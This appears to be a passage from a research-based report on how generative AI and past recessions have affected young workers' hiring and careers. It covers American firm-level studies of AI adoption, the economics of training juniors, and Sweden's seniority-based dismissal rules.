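| Hires still on the payroll at quarter end | −0.143 | −0.030 | −0.148 |
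| Separations from jobs that existed at quarter start | −0.087 | −0.115 | −0.089 |
| Net, on either count | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.24 |

Separations account for about four-fifths of the recent net loss if every hire counts, but hires account for about three-fifths if short jobs are excluded. The narrower count better measures access to a first regular job, since a job that lasts a few weeks is rarely the start of a career. It is still rough, because someone hired on the last day of the quarter counts as retained.

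On the narrower count, the 2001 downturn looks much like the recent period, with most of the loss coming from fewer hires. In 2008–09 most of it came from separations, as it did for young Spaniards whose temporary contracts ran out. Like the triple difference, a decline that comes mainly from reduced hiring is therefore not specific to AI. The statistics don't distinguish resignations from dismissals.

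Because young workers change jobs more often, Meng and Chen also calculated how many young people firms would have hired if young people's hiring rates had changed in proportion to those of older workers. In all three periods, young people's hiring in exposed industries, relative to other industries, was above this benchmark, so by this measure employers did not cut back on hiring the young more than on hiring older workers. Young people's separations were higher than the equivalent benchmark in all three periods, which fits poorly with the ADP finding that separations fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others.

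Hiring rates can mislead, however, when the workforce is shrinking. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker found that the hiring rate of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had largely recovered by early 2025, because the number of young workers had fallen. For example, when the firm described at the start cuts junior hiring from 30 a year to 20, its hiring rate first drops from 30% to 20% of its juniors. Once the number of juniors has settled at 67, 20 hires are again 30% of the total, even though the firm still hires ten fewer juniors a year than before.

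Tucker also separates hires into new posts from hires that replace people who have left. Both kinds of hiring fell abruptly for young workers, relative to older workers in the same industries, when ChatGPT came out. But the same comparison gives some evidence that trends in young people's employment, hiring and separations had already changed around the start of the pandemic. Possible reasons include remote work and rising education among workers in exposed occupations.

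Interest rates seem to explain only a minority of the decline. Exposed industries were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy, and Tucker estimates that such changes up to 2023 caused at most a quarter of young workers' relative loss of employment by mid-2025. Meng and Chen's own test was too weak to rule interest rates in or out.

### Sectors and surveys

The exposed industries are unevenly spread across the economy, so a problem in a few sectors could look like an effect of exposure. Meng and Chen tested this by reassigning the exposed label at random 999 times and recalculating the triple difference each time. A gap as large as the real one came up about 0.2% of the time when they shuffled the label across all industries, but about 12% of the time when they shuffled it only within broad sectors, which is too often to rule out chance.

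This weakens the link to AI more than it weakens the finding that young people lost ground. If weak demand had hit whole sectors, the most exposed industries in each sector would not necessarily have done worse than the others. Tucker found that higher exposure went with fewer young hires in most sectors, which is evidence against that explanation, although a handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth. Both results could be right if the direction holds in most sectors but each has too few industries for a firm estimate.

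The monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate records people's occupations, so it offers a separate check. Meng and Chen used it to compare 22- to 25-year-olds with people aged 30 to 49, in exposed and other occupations. The triple difference from July 2025 to September 2026 was −0.127, or about 12%, relative to the first ten months of 2022. It had been only −0.018 from ChatGPT's release to June 2025, although the payroll shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025. The later figure doesn't reflect an absolute loss, since the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed while the number in other occupations grew by about 8%.

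The survey estimate shrinks from −0.127 to −0.020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when each occupation in each state and month counts equally, however many people it employs. Either a few large groups account for the survey's decline, or much of it is noise from small samples. The same change hardly affected the estimate from official industry statistics, which stayed between −0.16 and −0.20. The industry statistics are therefore solid evidence of a relative loss among the youngest workers, and the survey adds little.

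In both sources, the loss is limited to people near the start of their careers. In the survey, it was 0.084 at ages 26 to 29 and almost nothing at ages 30 to 34. In the industry statistics, it was 0.154 at ages 22 to 24 and 0.029 at ages 25 to 34.

### What a bad start costs

If young Americans have lost as much ground as in a recession, studies of people who started work in past recessions suggest what may follow. These studies compare people who entered the labour market when and where unemployment was high with similar people who entered elsewhere or in other years. Von Wachter (2020), in *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults*, gives the typical equation:

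log earnings = α + γe + βe × U + θt + λs

Here U is the unemployment rate in the person's state in the year they entered the labour market, and e is the number of years since then. γe accounts for the usual growth of earnings with experience, θt for conditions in each calendar year, and λs for lasting differences between states. The quantity of interest, βe, is the change in earnings e years after entry for each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry.

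Students can delay graduation in a bad year, and those who do may differ from those who cannot. Researchers therefore use the year in which a student should have graduated, based on their age or the length of their course.

*The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college* (Kahn, 2010) used repeated survey interviews to follow white American men through the first two decades of their careers. The men graduated between 1979 and 1989, a period that includes the deep recession of the early 1980s. According to The American Prospect, each extra percentage point of unemployment reduced their wages by 6–7% at first and by 2.5% fifteen years after college.

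*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) used far more data, linking the records of Canadian men who left university between 1976 and 1995 to their tax returns and their employers' payrolls. A typical recession, which raised unemployment by 5 percentage points, reduced graduates' earnings by about 9% in the first year. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after ten.

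In *Unlucky Cohorts*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2018) studied Americans of all education levels who started work between 1976 and 2015. Their survey data did not record where or when each person entered the labour market, so they inferred the year from age and schooling and assumed the person had entered in their current state of residence. To check whether moving or delaying graduation distorted the results, they repeated the analysis with the unemployment rate people would have faced had they followed the usual migration and schooling patterns of their birth state. The estimates were very similar.

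| | Kahn | Oreopoulos and colleagues | Schwandt and von Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | White male US graduates, 1979–1989 | Male Canadian graduates, 1976–1995 | All US entrants, 1976–2015 |
| Rise in unemployment | 1 point | 5 points | 3 points |
| Initial loss | 6–7% of wages | 9% of earnings | 11% of earnings |
| Later loss | 2.5% after 15 years | 2% after 9 years, then none | 2.6% after 10 years, then none |

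Estimates of the initial loss per point of unemployment range from about 2% in Canada to 6–7% in Kahn's study. Kahn's figures are the least representative, because they come from a small sample and depend largely on one severe recession. Von Wachter concludes from the wider literature that a typical recession initially cuts entrants' earnings by 10–15%, and that the loss fades over 10 to 15 years. Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that a three-point rise in unemployment costs the average entrant about 60% of one year's pay in total, or 6% of their earnings over the first ten years. Household income falls by about half as much, partly because more of those affected receive food assistance.

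Working less explains about two-thirds of the earnings loss in the first three years, but later, when most people have found steady work, about two-thirds of it comes from lower hourly pay. Some harm outlasts the earnings gap. *Socio-Economic Decline and Death* (Schwandt and von Wachter 2020) reports that people who came of age in the early-1980s recession had higher mortality from their late thirties onward.

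Disadvantaged entrants lose the most in a downturn. In the American data, people who had not finished high school lost about 5% of their earnings over the first three years for each percentage-point rise in the unemployment rate. Non-white entrants also lost more than average, mainly because they spent more time out of work. College graduates lost about half as much as the average entrant. Dario Amodei forecasts that graduates in office jobs will bear the loss, which would partly reverse this pattern.

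Recessions reduce some graduates' earnings much more than others'. Oreopoulos and colleagues ranked graduates by the earnings predicted by their university and subject, with humanities degrees near the bottom. The lowest fifth earned about 15% less in the first year after a recession and still earned about 7.5% less after ten years. The highest fifth earned 7.5% less at first, but the gap fell below 2% within four years.

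In the Canadian data, a rise in unemployment two or three years after graduation did much less damage than one in the year of graduation. This fits the age pattern in the recent American figures, where the loss almost disappears by the early thirties.

### How people catch up

Young workers normally improve their pay by changing jobs. Americans have seven employers on average in their first ten years of work, and their annual earnings roughly double over that time, according to von Wachter. A recession disrupts this process because well-paying firms cut hiring, and graduates start at smaller firms that pay less.

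Oreopoulos and colleagues tracked graduates from one employer to the next. For the first four or five years, people who graduated in a recession changed jobs more often than others and moved to firms that paid better. After that, they caught up mostly through raises within the same firm. Differences in employers explained 40–50% of the earnings loss. Moving to another province contributed little to their recovery.

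The most advantaged graduates caught up in the quality of their employers within four years. The least advantaged changed jobs hardly more often than usual and were still at lower-paying firms ten years later. Oreopoulos and colleagues explain this with a model in which some people receive job offers more slowly, and changing jobs becomes harder with age as people buy homes and start families. Those who receive few offers settle down before a good one arrives, so a one-year slump can reduce their pay permanently. In simulations, a larger initial shock leaves more people stuck.

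Kahn puts more weight on skills. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*, she suggests that recession graduates may take several years to get the kind of job they wanted, and are then behind luckier graduates who spent that time learning the work. The two explanations are compatible, but they imply different remedies. Any late starter needs a vacancy, but one who lacks training also needs an employer willing to teach a 27-year-old what it normally teaches a 23-year-old.

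### If the entry jobs do not return

People who graduate in a recession catch up by moving into jobs that open up when demand returns. If AI has permanently eliminated entry-level openings, how quickly new graduates recover depends on whether firms hire experienced people who started elsewhere.

Suppose a class of 100 graduates finds a third fewer good openings than usual, so 67 start at good employers and 33 take jobs that pay 30% less. The class then earns 9.9% less than it would have. The table shows how this loss shrinks if one in five of those still in the worse jobs moves to a good employer each year, and if only one in twenty does.

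| Years after graduation | Loss if one in five moves up each year | Loss if one in twenty moves up each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 5.9% |

If one in five graduates moves up each year, the loss shrinks roughly as it did for Canadians who graduated in a recession. If only one in twenty does, more than half of the loss remains after ten years, even though it was no larger at the start.

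There are reasons to expect the faster rate. Firms still employ growing numbers of experienced staff in exposed occupations, and if they train fewer juniors now, they will have fewer people with five years' experience later. That would give them reason to recruit from outside the usual career path. Young people may also recover in different work, as many American women did in the 1920s when they became typists instead of telephone operators.

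Two things point to the slower rate. In a profession where people learn by doing the simplest tasks, three years in a restaurant or a shop do not count as experience. Von Wachter also notes that the first job after a recession affected the whole career of economists with doctorates, and possibly of business school graduates.

A lasting cut in openings would also leave more graduates competing for better jobs. A two-year recession leaves two classes competing, or 66 people in the example. If the openings never return, another 33 people join them each year, with no increase in the vacancies they could move into. The model of Oreopoulos and colleagues implies that more of them would reach the age at which people stop looking for better jobs.

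Hiring rates in the ADP records have fallen at all ages, and EPI considers a depressed hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties in 2026. Graduates who started badly in 2023 or 2024 therefore have fewer chances to change employers than those who started in most earlier recessions had during the recovery. If hiring is weak because employers are generally cautious, those chances should improve when the caution passes, whatever AI does to entry-level tasks.

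The recession studies would probably miss such a loss, because they measure a bad start by the unemployment rate at entry, and American unemployment has stayed low. With unemployment near its normal level, their equation predicts almost no scarring for the classes of 2023 to 2026, even if many graduates never got the job they trained for. A researcher would instead have to follow the people who were not hired into exposed occupations, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed the telephone operators.

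### Graduates who started after 2005

Graduates who entered the labour market around the 2008–09 recession offer a partial test of what happens when an economy recovers but its newest workers do not. Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, studied American college graduates aged 22 to 40 between 1979 and 2019. He separated the effect of entry year from the effects of age and current economic conditions, and compared each entry class with the trend among graduates who entered between 1984 and 2000.

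Graduates who entered the labor market in 2009 had wages about 2% below the trend, in line with the pattern from earlier recessions. Later classes had wages at or above the trend. Rothstein estimates that each extra percentage point of unemployment at entry reduces wages by about 1% in the first four years, and that the effect disappears by the time workers reach their early thirties.

Employment did not recover in the same way. Graduates who entered the labor market in 2010 had an employment rate about 2 percentage points lower than expected for their age and the state of the economy. The pattern from earlier recessions explained only about half of the shortfall among those who entered between 2009 and 2012. Rothstein also found that high unemployment at entry reduced a class's employment rate for as long as he could observe it, so some people who missed out on a first job may never have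 fully caught up.

The decline in new graduates' employment began before the recession, with the class of about 2005, and continued after the recovery. Graduates in 2015 entered a strong labour market, but their employment rate was still 3 points below the trend. The recovery of the 2010s raised employment among established graduates but not among new entrants. Rothstein considers obsolete skills an unlikely reason, since new graduates have the most recent training. He thinks a less dynamic labour market, with a wider gap between insiders and outsiders, fits the evidence better.

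The most recent classes in these data had worked for only a few years, so their figures could still improve. The size of the shortfall also depends on assuming that the 1984 to 2000 trend would have continued. But the break around 2005 appeared in every version of the analysis, including one that allowed for young workers' greater sensitivity to current economic conditions.

ADP records since 2022 also show fewer people getting in and normal pay for those who do. In Rothstein's data this pattern began about 17 years before ChatGPT, so part of the recent weakness may belong to an older trend. This also means that a strong economy may not be enough to repair a bad start. Canadians who graduated in recessions had halved their earnings loss within five years. To match them, Americans who started work in 2024 would have to do the same by 2029.

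## American firms that adopted generative AI: junior hiring and training

Young Americans lost about as much ground in AI-exposed industries during two recessions before generative AI existed as they have recently, so industry-wide figures cannot show that AI caused the recent loss. Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not is a closer test. The best evidence of this kind comes from large companies that bought an AI coding assistant. Adopting it cut their hiring of junior programmers by an estimated 40%, while hiring of experienced programmers held up and departures did not rise. How long such a loss lasts depends partly on whether firms still gain from training beginners and whether AI becomes as capable as their experienced staff.

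### Firms that advertised for AI staff

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job adverts collected by Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. The May 2026 revision covers 65 million workers at about 281,000 American firms from 2015 to early 2025. Revelio assigns each job one of seven seniority levels, based on the job itself and the person's work history and age. Hosseini and Lichtinger count the lowest two levels as junior and the rest as senior.

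The study counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build the technology into the firm's work, because no public register shows which firms use AI. A search of 199 million adverts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" returned 603,000 matches, and a language model picked out the 132,000 that were really for such a role. These came from 10,433 firms, which account for under 4% of the firms in the sample but about 16% of its jobs. Firms whose staff use chatbots but that never advertised for an integrator fall into the comparison group, which probably makes the measured effect too small.

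From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. It began to fall behind in the first quarter of 2023, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of firm-wide troubles, also gave a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%. Among junior jobs at adopters, employment in those most exposed to AI fell about 7% relative to the least exposed.

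After the start of 2023, adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter, relative to other firms, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger put the drop in hiring at about 80%, but they divide it by 5.06, the average number of junior hires across all firms. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms, and their own averages imply roughly 15 junior hires per quarter, so the drop was closer to 25%. The smaller figure also fits the employment result. Adopters had about 226 juniors on average, and a net loss of 2.9 per quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8%. An 80% cut in their hiring would have reduced their junior staff by more than 25%.

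### Adopters differ from other firms

Almost a quarter of the adopters, meaning firms that recruit AI specialists, are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and one in five has its headquarters in California. Such firms may have cut junior hiring after 2022 because credit became expensive or because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

Hosseini and Lichtinger reply that junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved together for eight years before 2023, and that the gap remains when they compare firms within the same industry. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly to unexpected interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021. This is somewhat reassuring, but those changes were mild compared with the rapid rate rises of 2022 and 2023.

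The timing is harder to explain, because only about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had placed their first integrator advert when the group's junior employment began to fall. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month were placing their first. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over soon, since leaving a post empty costs less than dismissing someone later. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. But this explanation cannot be tested with these data. If managers expected too much of AI, some of the hiring may return.

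A second analysis, which tracks each firm before and after its first integrator advert, is more convincing. Junior employment showed no unusual movement in the eight quarters before the advert, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. The advert's date is still only a rough guide to when a firm began to use AI.

### The coding assistant Copilot

Evidence on GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests and explains computer code, at first seemed by contrast to link adoption to more entry-level hiring. Matthew Baird, Mar Carpanelli and two colleagues at LinkedIn and GitHub compared about 26,000 firms between 2018 and 2024. *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, Amor's interview with Carpanelli, reports that firms that adopted Copilot were 3–5% more likely than similar firms to hire a software engineer in a given month,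 and 6.6% more likely to hire one at entry level. The effect was larger where more staff used the tool. The researchers also checked share prices and found no sign that adopters had simply been doing better financially.

These figures measure the chance of hiring anyone, rather than the number hired. A firm that used to hire three juniors in each of six months a year and now hires one in each of seven is more likely to hire in any given month, but its yearly total has fallen from 18 to 7. Carpanelli also told Amor that early adopters were not a random sample and that the hiring result needed re-examining now that AI can carry out whole programming tasks.

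*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) shows that comparing adopters with other firms can easily mislead. Firms that later bought Copilot had recruited heavily in 2021 and slowed hiring sharply in 2022, before it was on sale to companies. Relative to other firms, their technical hiring fell by 10% after ChatGPT's release, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7% because they had kept the people they recruited in the boom. The same comparison can therefore suggest that AI reduces employment or increases it, depending on whether it uses hiring or headcount.

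To avoid this problem, Raymond and Dillon used the dates of firms' contract reviews with GitHub. They studied 5,414 large firms in the Americas and Europe that employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already stored their code on GitHub when it began selling Copilot to companies in January 2023. Lawyers, security staff and buyers at such firms have to approve new software, and they already meet GitHub at regular reviews, on dates set before Copilot went on sale. A firm with a review in February 2023 could therefore buy Copilot more easily than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

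A year after the review, firms were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers. Since the review changed the decision of only about one firm in five, the effect on those firms must have been larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it by dividing the change in hiring, measured in logarithms, by the change in adoption:

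−0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or a fall of about 34%

Quarterly data show a fall of 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%. The 7.6% estimate is more reliable, and it does not depend on the assumption that reviews affected hiring only through Copilot. Other checks support that assumption. Reviews before 2023 had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after 2023 had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would have reduced.

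Departures did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12%. The number of technical staff did not change significantly either. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of its technical staff. A researcher who looked only at headcount could easily have concluded that Copilot had no effect.

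Raymond and Dillon then used a language model to estimate, from pre-2023 job descriptions, how much of each role was coding. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. Hiring fell for juniors in the roles with the most coding, but neither coding nor low seniority alone predicted a fall. At firms that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, and the share of junior technical recruits who went into the four most code-heavy roles dropped from 72% to 52%. Hiring of experienced software engineers showed no clear decline, but firms became choosier. The ones they hired had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a postgraduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points.

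The study covers large firms up to June 2025 and a single tool that mainly completed code as people typed. Dillon works for Microsoft, which also owns LinkedIn, but the result does little to promote the product. Raymond and Dillon rely on LinkedIn profiles, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger, so the two studies could share errors in the data.

Technical hiring at these firms fell 29% between 2022 and 2024. Copilot explains between a tenth and about half of that fall, based on Raymond and Dillon's estimates. The rest must have other causes, such as interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom or other uses of AI.

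### Growth at firms that use AI

A firm that becomes more productive may win customers and need more people. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that demand fell for the tasks that AI could do, but overall employment changed little because adopting firms grew. Their measures cover 2010 to 2023, so they mostly describe earlier kinds of AI. Growing firms may still hire fewer juniors if the new jobs need experience.

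Hampole and colleagues also found that an occupation loses less employment when its exposure is confined to a few tasks, because workers can put their time into the others. Juniors, though, often have few other tasks to move to. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that in Denmark, changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged AI use.

### Why AI may replace juniors and help seniors

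In experiments, AI usually helps beginners most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for new staff. These findings can still be consistent with firms wanting fewer beginners, because the experiments gave everyone the same tasks, whereas in most firms juniors and seniors do different work.

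Suppose ten juniors spend 60% of their time writing first drafts and 40% checking facts. If software writes the drafts, four juniors can do the checking. If it also makes them 25% faster at checking, 3.2 are enough, and the firm would need about three times as much work to keep all ten. Each junior is more productive, but the firm needs fewer of them. Demand for juniors could partly recover if the software made them good enough to take over work from seniors.

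Hosseini and Lichtinger examined 355,000 job adverts from 1,000 firms. At firms that adopted generative AI, tasks exposed to AI became rarer in junior adverts relative to other firms, though this result is only marginally significant. Senior adverts showed no such change. They found no sign that tasks once typical of seniors had moved into junior jobs.

One reason for the difference is that new graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. Language models learn from text, so they acquire much of what people can write down, such as the rules of a programming language or the standard clauses of a contract. People mostly learn on the job which client will object to a proposal, or which part of an old system breaks when someone changes it.

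Raymond and Dillon add that a manager can describe a junior's coding task, hand it over and check the result with little effort. An experienced engineer's coding is hard to separate from designing the system, coordinating with other teams and taking responsibility for the outcome. This fits the payroll finding that young people's employment grew more slowly where people used AI to automate tasks. Raymond and Dillon also found that firms raised their requirements for senior programmers, whereas firms could have lowered them if AI gave every employee the equivalent of experience.

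### Why firms may stop training

Firms need experienced workers, but training beginners may not be profitable for any single firm. The economist Gary Becker observed that a firm has little reason to pay for training in general skills, because a rival can hire the employee afterward. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, employers solved this by having juniors do useful work as they learned. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts.

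The next table shows a made-up firm that trains a junior for two years. The junior earns $100,000 a year and takes up $30,000 of senior colleagues' time. Once the junior is trained, the firm has to pay nearly as much as rivals offer, so it makes only $30,000 in profit before the employee leaves. AI then takes over half of the work juniors did.

| Over two years, per junior | Before AI | After AI |
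|---|---|---|
| Pay | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Senior colleagues' time | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Value of the junior's work | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Net cost of training | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Profit after training | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Gain or loss for the firm | +$10,000 | −$110,000 |

The training may still be worthwhile for the economy. If it lets the employee produce $80,000 more a year, it covers its cost in less than two years. But most of the gain goes to the employee and to later employers. If many firms stop training, experienced staff become scarce and their pay rises. This does not help a firm that trains people, because it has to match the higher offers to keep them.

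Graduates could in principle pay for their training by accepting lower salaries. In the example, the firm would break even if it paid them $45,000 a year instead of $100,000. Many could not live on that, and a promise to repay the firm later is hard to enforce. In the ADP records, young recruits' starting pay had no clear relation to AI exposure, so there is little sign that graduates are accepting lower pay to cover their training.

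AI can also make training more valuable. Garicano and Rayo, in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a career in which juniors do menial work in exchange for training. AI reduces the value of that work but may increase what a fully trained person can produce. In their model, the outcome depends on the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If this ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, careers are at least as profitable as before AI. If it is below *e*, training becomes shorter, and further advances in AI can end it altogether.

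Suppose an expert produces $200,000 a year and a novice who barely outperforms AI produces $60,000. The ratio is 3.3, so training is safe. If AI improves until a novice has to produce $90,000 to outperform it, the ratio drops to 2.2 and training is no longer safe. If the same AI also raises the expert's output to $270,000, the ratio is 3.0 and training is safe again. A profession in which AI greatly raises experts' output may therefore keep training beginners, even if AI does most of the work beginners used to do.

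Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers what happens to the whole economy. In his model, people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts, and novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts. Firms automate more entry-level work than is good for society, because they ignore the lost learning of people who will mostly work elsewhere. The resulting fall in yearly growth, in percentage points, is

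100 × (1 + g) × [1 − (1 − a × x^(1/θ))^(θ/T)]

Here a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI automates, and g is growth before AI, set at 2%. x is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge (65%), θ measures how much experts differ in skill (0.5), and T is the length of each career stage (20 years). If AI automates 30% of entry-level tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.35 percentage points. Automation also raises output immediately, by 7% on the optimistic forecast Ide uses. Slower growth would cancel that gain within 20 years and by 2100 leave output 14% lower than it would have been without AI. If AI automates 5% of the tasks, annual growth falls by only 0.05 points.

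Ide presents these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. The calculation assumes AI only replaces entry-level work, and it leaves out any new ideas AI contributes, which could outweigh the loss. It also assumes every entry-level task teaches something. Copying figures between spreadsheets may teach very little, so automating it might not reduce learning.

The training models show how a loss that starts as a hiring cut could last. In a further calculation, Ide assumes that firms create new junior roles after 20 years. Growth then recovers, but the economy permanently has less tacit knowledge. AI systems that give people expert advice could make up for some of the missing knowledge, though they may also weaken novices' motivation to learn by doing.

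Public money could change a firm's decision. In the example, a subsidy of 55% of the junior's pay would let the firm break even. Silicon Continent reports that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs for certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share training costs.

### How long skill will protect seniors

Severance pay protected established staff in Spain after 2008, but the senior Americans in these studies kept their jobs mainly because AI could not do enough of their work. That protection is less stable than severance rules, which change only when governments change them, because the range of work AI can do has been growing every few months.

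Job adverts suggest that senior work is also exposed to AI. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used language models to classify the tasks in 9.4 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. Senior adverts contained more work that AI could speed up than junior ones did, and firms moved their senior recruitment away from exposed jobs earlier. Junior jobs changed in more ways, as firms both shifted their openings and rewrote the tasks in them. These changes in the mix of adverts do not show that firms employ fewer senior people.

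METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Researchers first time human experts on tasks of different lengths (foxphilip, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*). They then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time a human needs. The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is what METR calls the model's time horizon. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, it was already working on ways to measure longer time horizons (METR, 2026).

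The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

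These measurements largely cover software tasks with answers that researchers can check, not employment. A senior employee also has to decide what is worth doing, persuade colleagues and answer for mistakes. A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, and the tasks it can handle are shorter if an employer requires it to succeed 80% of the time. But the measurements do show how quickly the firm studies have become outdated. Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end in March 2025 and Raymond and Dillon's in June 2025, so both describe seniors working with much weaker tools than those now available.

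The payroll records run a year longer, to June 2026, and workers aged 35 to 49 in exposed occupations had still not fallen behind. If AI learns to design systems and review other people's work, American employers could dismiss senior staff at little legal cost and would save more on each of them than on a junior. The losses would then come through separations and reach mid-career workers, whom dismissal costs largely protected in Spain.

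## Sweden and its neighbours since 2022: seniority rules and AI

American firms have mostly kept their experienced staff even though they could dismiss them cheaply. Swedish law requires firms to dismiss the most recently hired people first when work runs short. If such rules make AI reduce employment more among new entrants, Sweden should show the effect. By early 2025, young people's employment in Swedish occupations exposed to AI had fallen relative to other jobs at the same employers. But the fall came mainly from reduced hiring, which the seniority rule does not cover, and out-of-date occupation records may account for part of it. Similar studies in Finland and Norway found no general loss of employment among young workers, and Danish researchers could not trace any such loss to firms that used AI.

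### The order of dismissal

Section 22 of Sweden's *Employment Protection Act* (1982) sets out the seniority rule. An employer that gives notice because of a shortage of work must rank its staff by their total time with the firm and dismiss those with the shortest service first. Age matters only when two people have equal service, in which case the older one stays. A 45-year-old who joined last spring therefore has to leave before a 24-year-old who joined the year before.

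According to Verksamt's *Termination of employment due to shortage of work*, a government guide for businesses, a shortage of work can result from a reorganisation as well as from falling sales, and the employer judges whether one exists without having to prove it. A firm that gives junior tasks to software could therefore follow the same procedure as one that has lost its customers.

The employer makes a separate seniority list for each site and each collective agreement, so office and factory staff often rank separately. Someone who can stay only by moving to a different job must be qualified for it. PTK (2023), a council of white-collar unions, explains that the employer decides what each job requires, but the requirements must be relevant, and the employer must prove any claim that a person does not meet them. Firms and unions can agree on a different order. A firm that breaks the rules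 owes damages, but a court cannot cancel a dismissal on that ground alone.

The seniority order does not matter for many new entrants because they have so little job protection. Probation lasts up to six months, and an employer can end the job before the period is over. A fixed-term job ends on its expiry date without notice, and normally becomes permanent only after more than 12 months with the same employer. Permanent staff receive one month's notice in their first two years, rising to six months after ten years.

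The Act also favours former staff when a firm starts hiring again. People who lost their jobs because of a shortage of work, and who had worked there for more than 12 months in the past three years, have first claim on vacancies they are qualified for. The claim lasts until nine months after their job ended. School-leavers and graduates who have never worked at the firm come after them.

### The 2022 changes

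Until 2022, only employers with at most ten staff could exempt people from the order of dismissal, and only up to two, under a rule in Svensk författningssamling (2000), the official collection of Swedish laws. Since 1 October 2022, every employer can exempt up to three, according to L&E Global (2022), an alliance of employment law firms. The employer does not have to explain its choice, but must wait three months before exempting anyone else.

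Suppose a firm has hired one programmer a year for ten years and must now cut three. Normally the three newest would leave. If the firm exempts the newest because she is the only one who can maintain its AI system, the programmers with two, three and four years' service leave instead. Exemptions only help people who would otherwise lose their jobs, so they mostly protect one recent recruit at the expense of another.

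The exemptions also matter less in large firms. Under the Act, a firm that cuts 100 of 1,000 posts can exempt only three people. According to Svenskt Näringsliv, the employers' confederation, firms bound by the national main agreement may instead exempt three blue-collar and three white-collar staff per site, or 15% of those leaving, up to 10% of employees.

Sweden's 2022 reform relaxed its "last in, first out" seniority rule two months before ChatGPT came out. The Government Offices of Sweden presented the reform as giving employers more flexibility to match skills to their needs. It probably had little effect on young people's jobs. The economist Peter Skogman Thoursie studied the earlier exemption for small firms and found that it had not led them to hire more people. Its only visible result was a small rise in departures among workers aged 55 to 64. He concluded that employers could already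 get around the rule by other means.

### Job adverts and interest rates

*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) studies job adverts and employment separately. The adverts are 4.6 million listings from Platsbanken, the Swedish Public Employment Service's job site, for January 2020 to February 2026. The paper ranks occupations with the DAIOE index, which compares what AI systems can do on standard tests with the work each occupation involves, and treats the top quarter as exposed. Statisticians, economists and software developers rank near the top, and roofers and construction labourers near the bottom.

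The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Job adverts then started to fall in occupations at every level of exposure to AI. In exposed occupations they fell about 12% relative to the others after the rate rise, and about 6% further after ChatGPT, though this further fall could be due to chance. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that expensive credit, rather than AI, caused the broad decline.

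The split between the two causes depends on how the researchers measure exposure. When they replaced their index with the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, exposed occupations lost only 2% of their adverts after the rate rise and 9% after ChatGPT's release. With either measure, neither fall was statistically significant once they allowed exposed occupations to follow their own trend.

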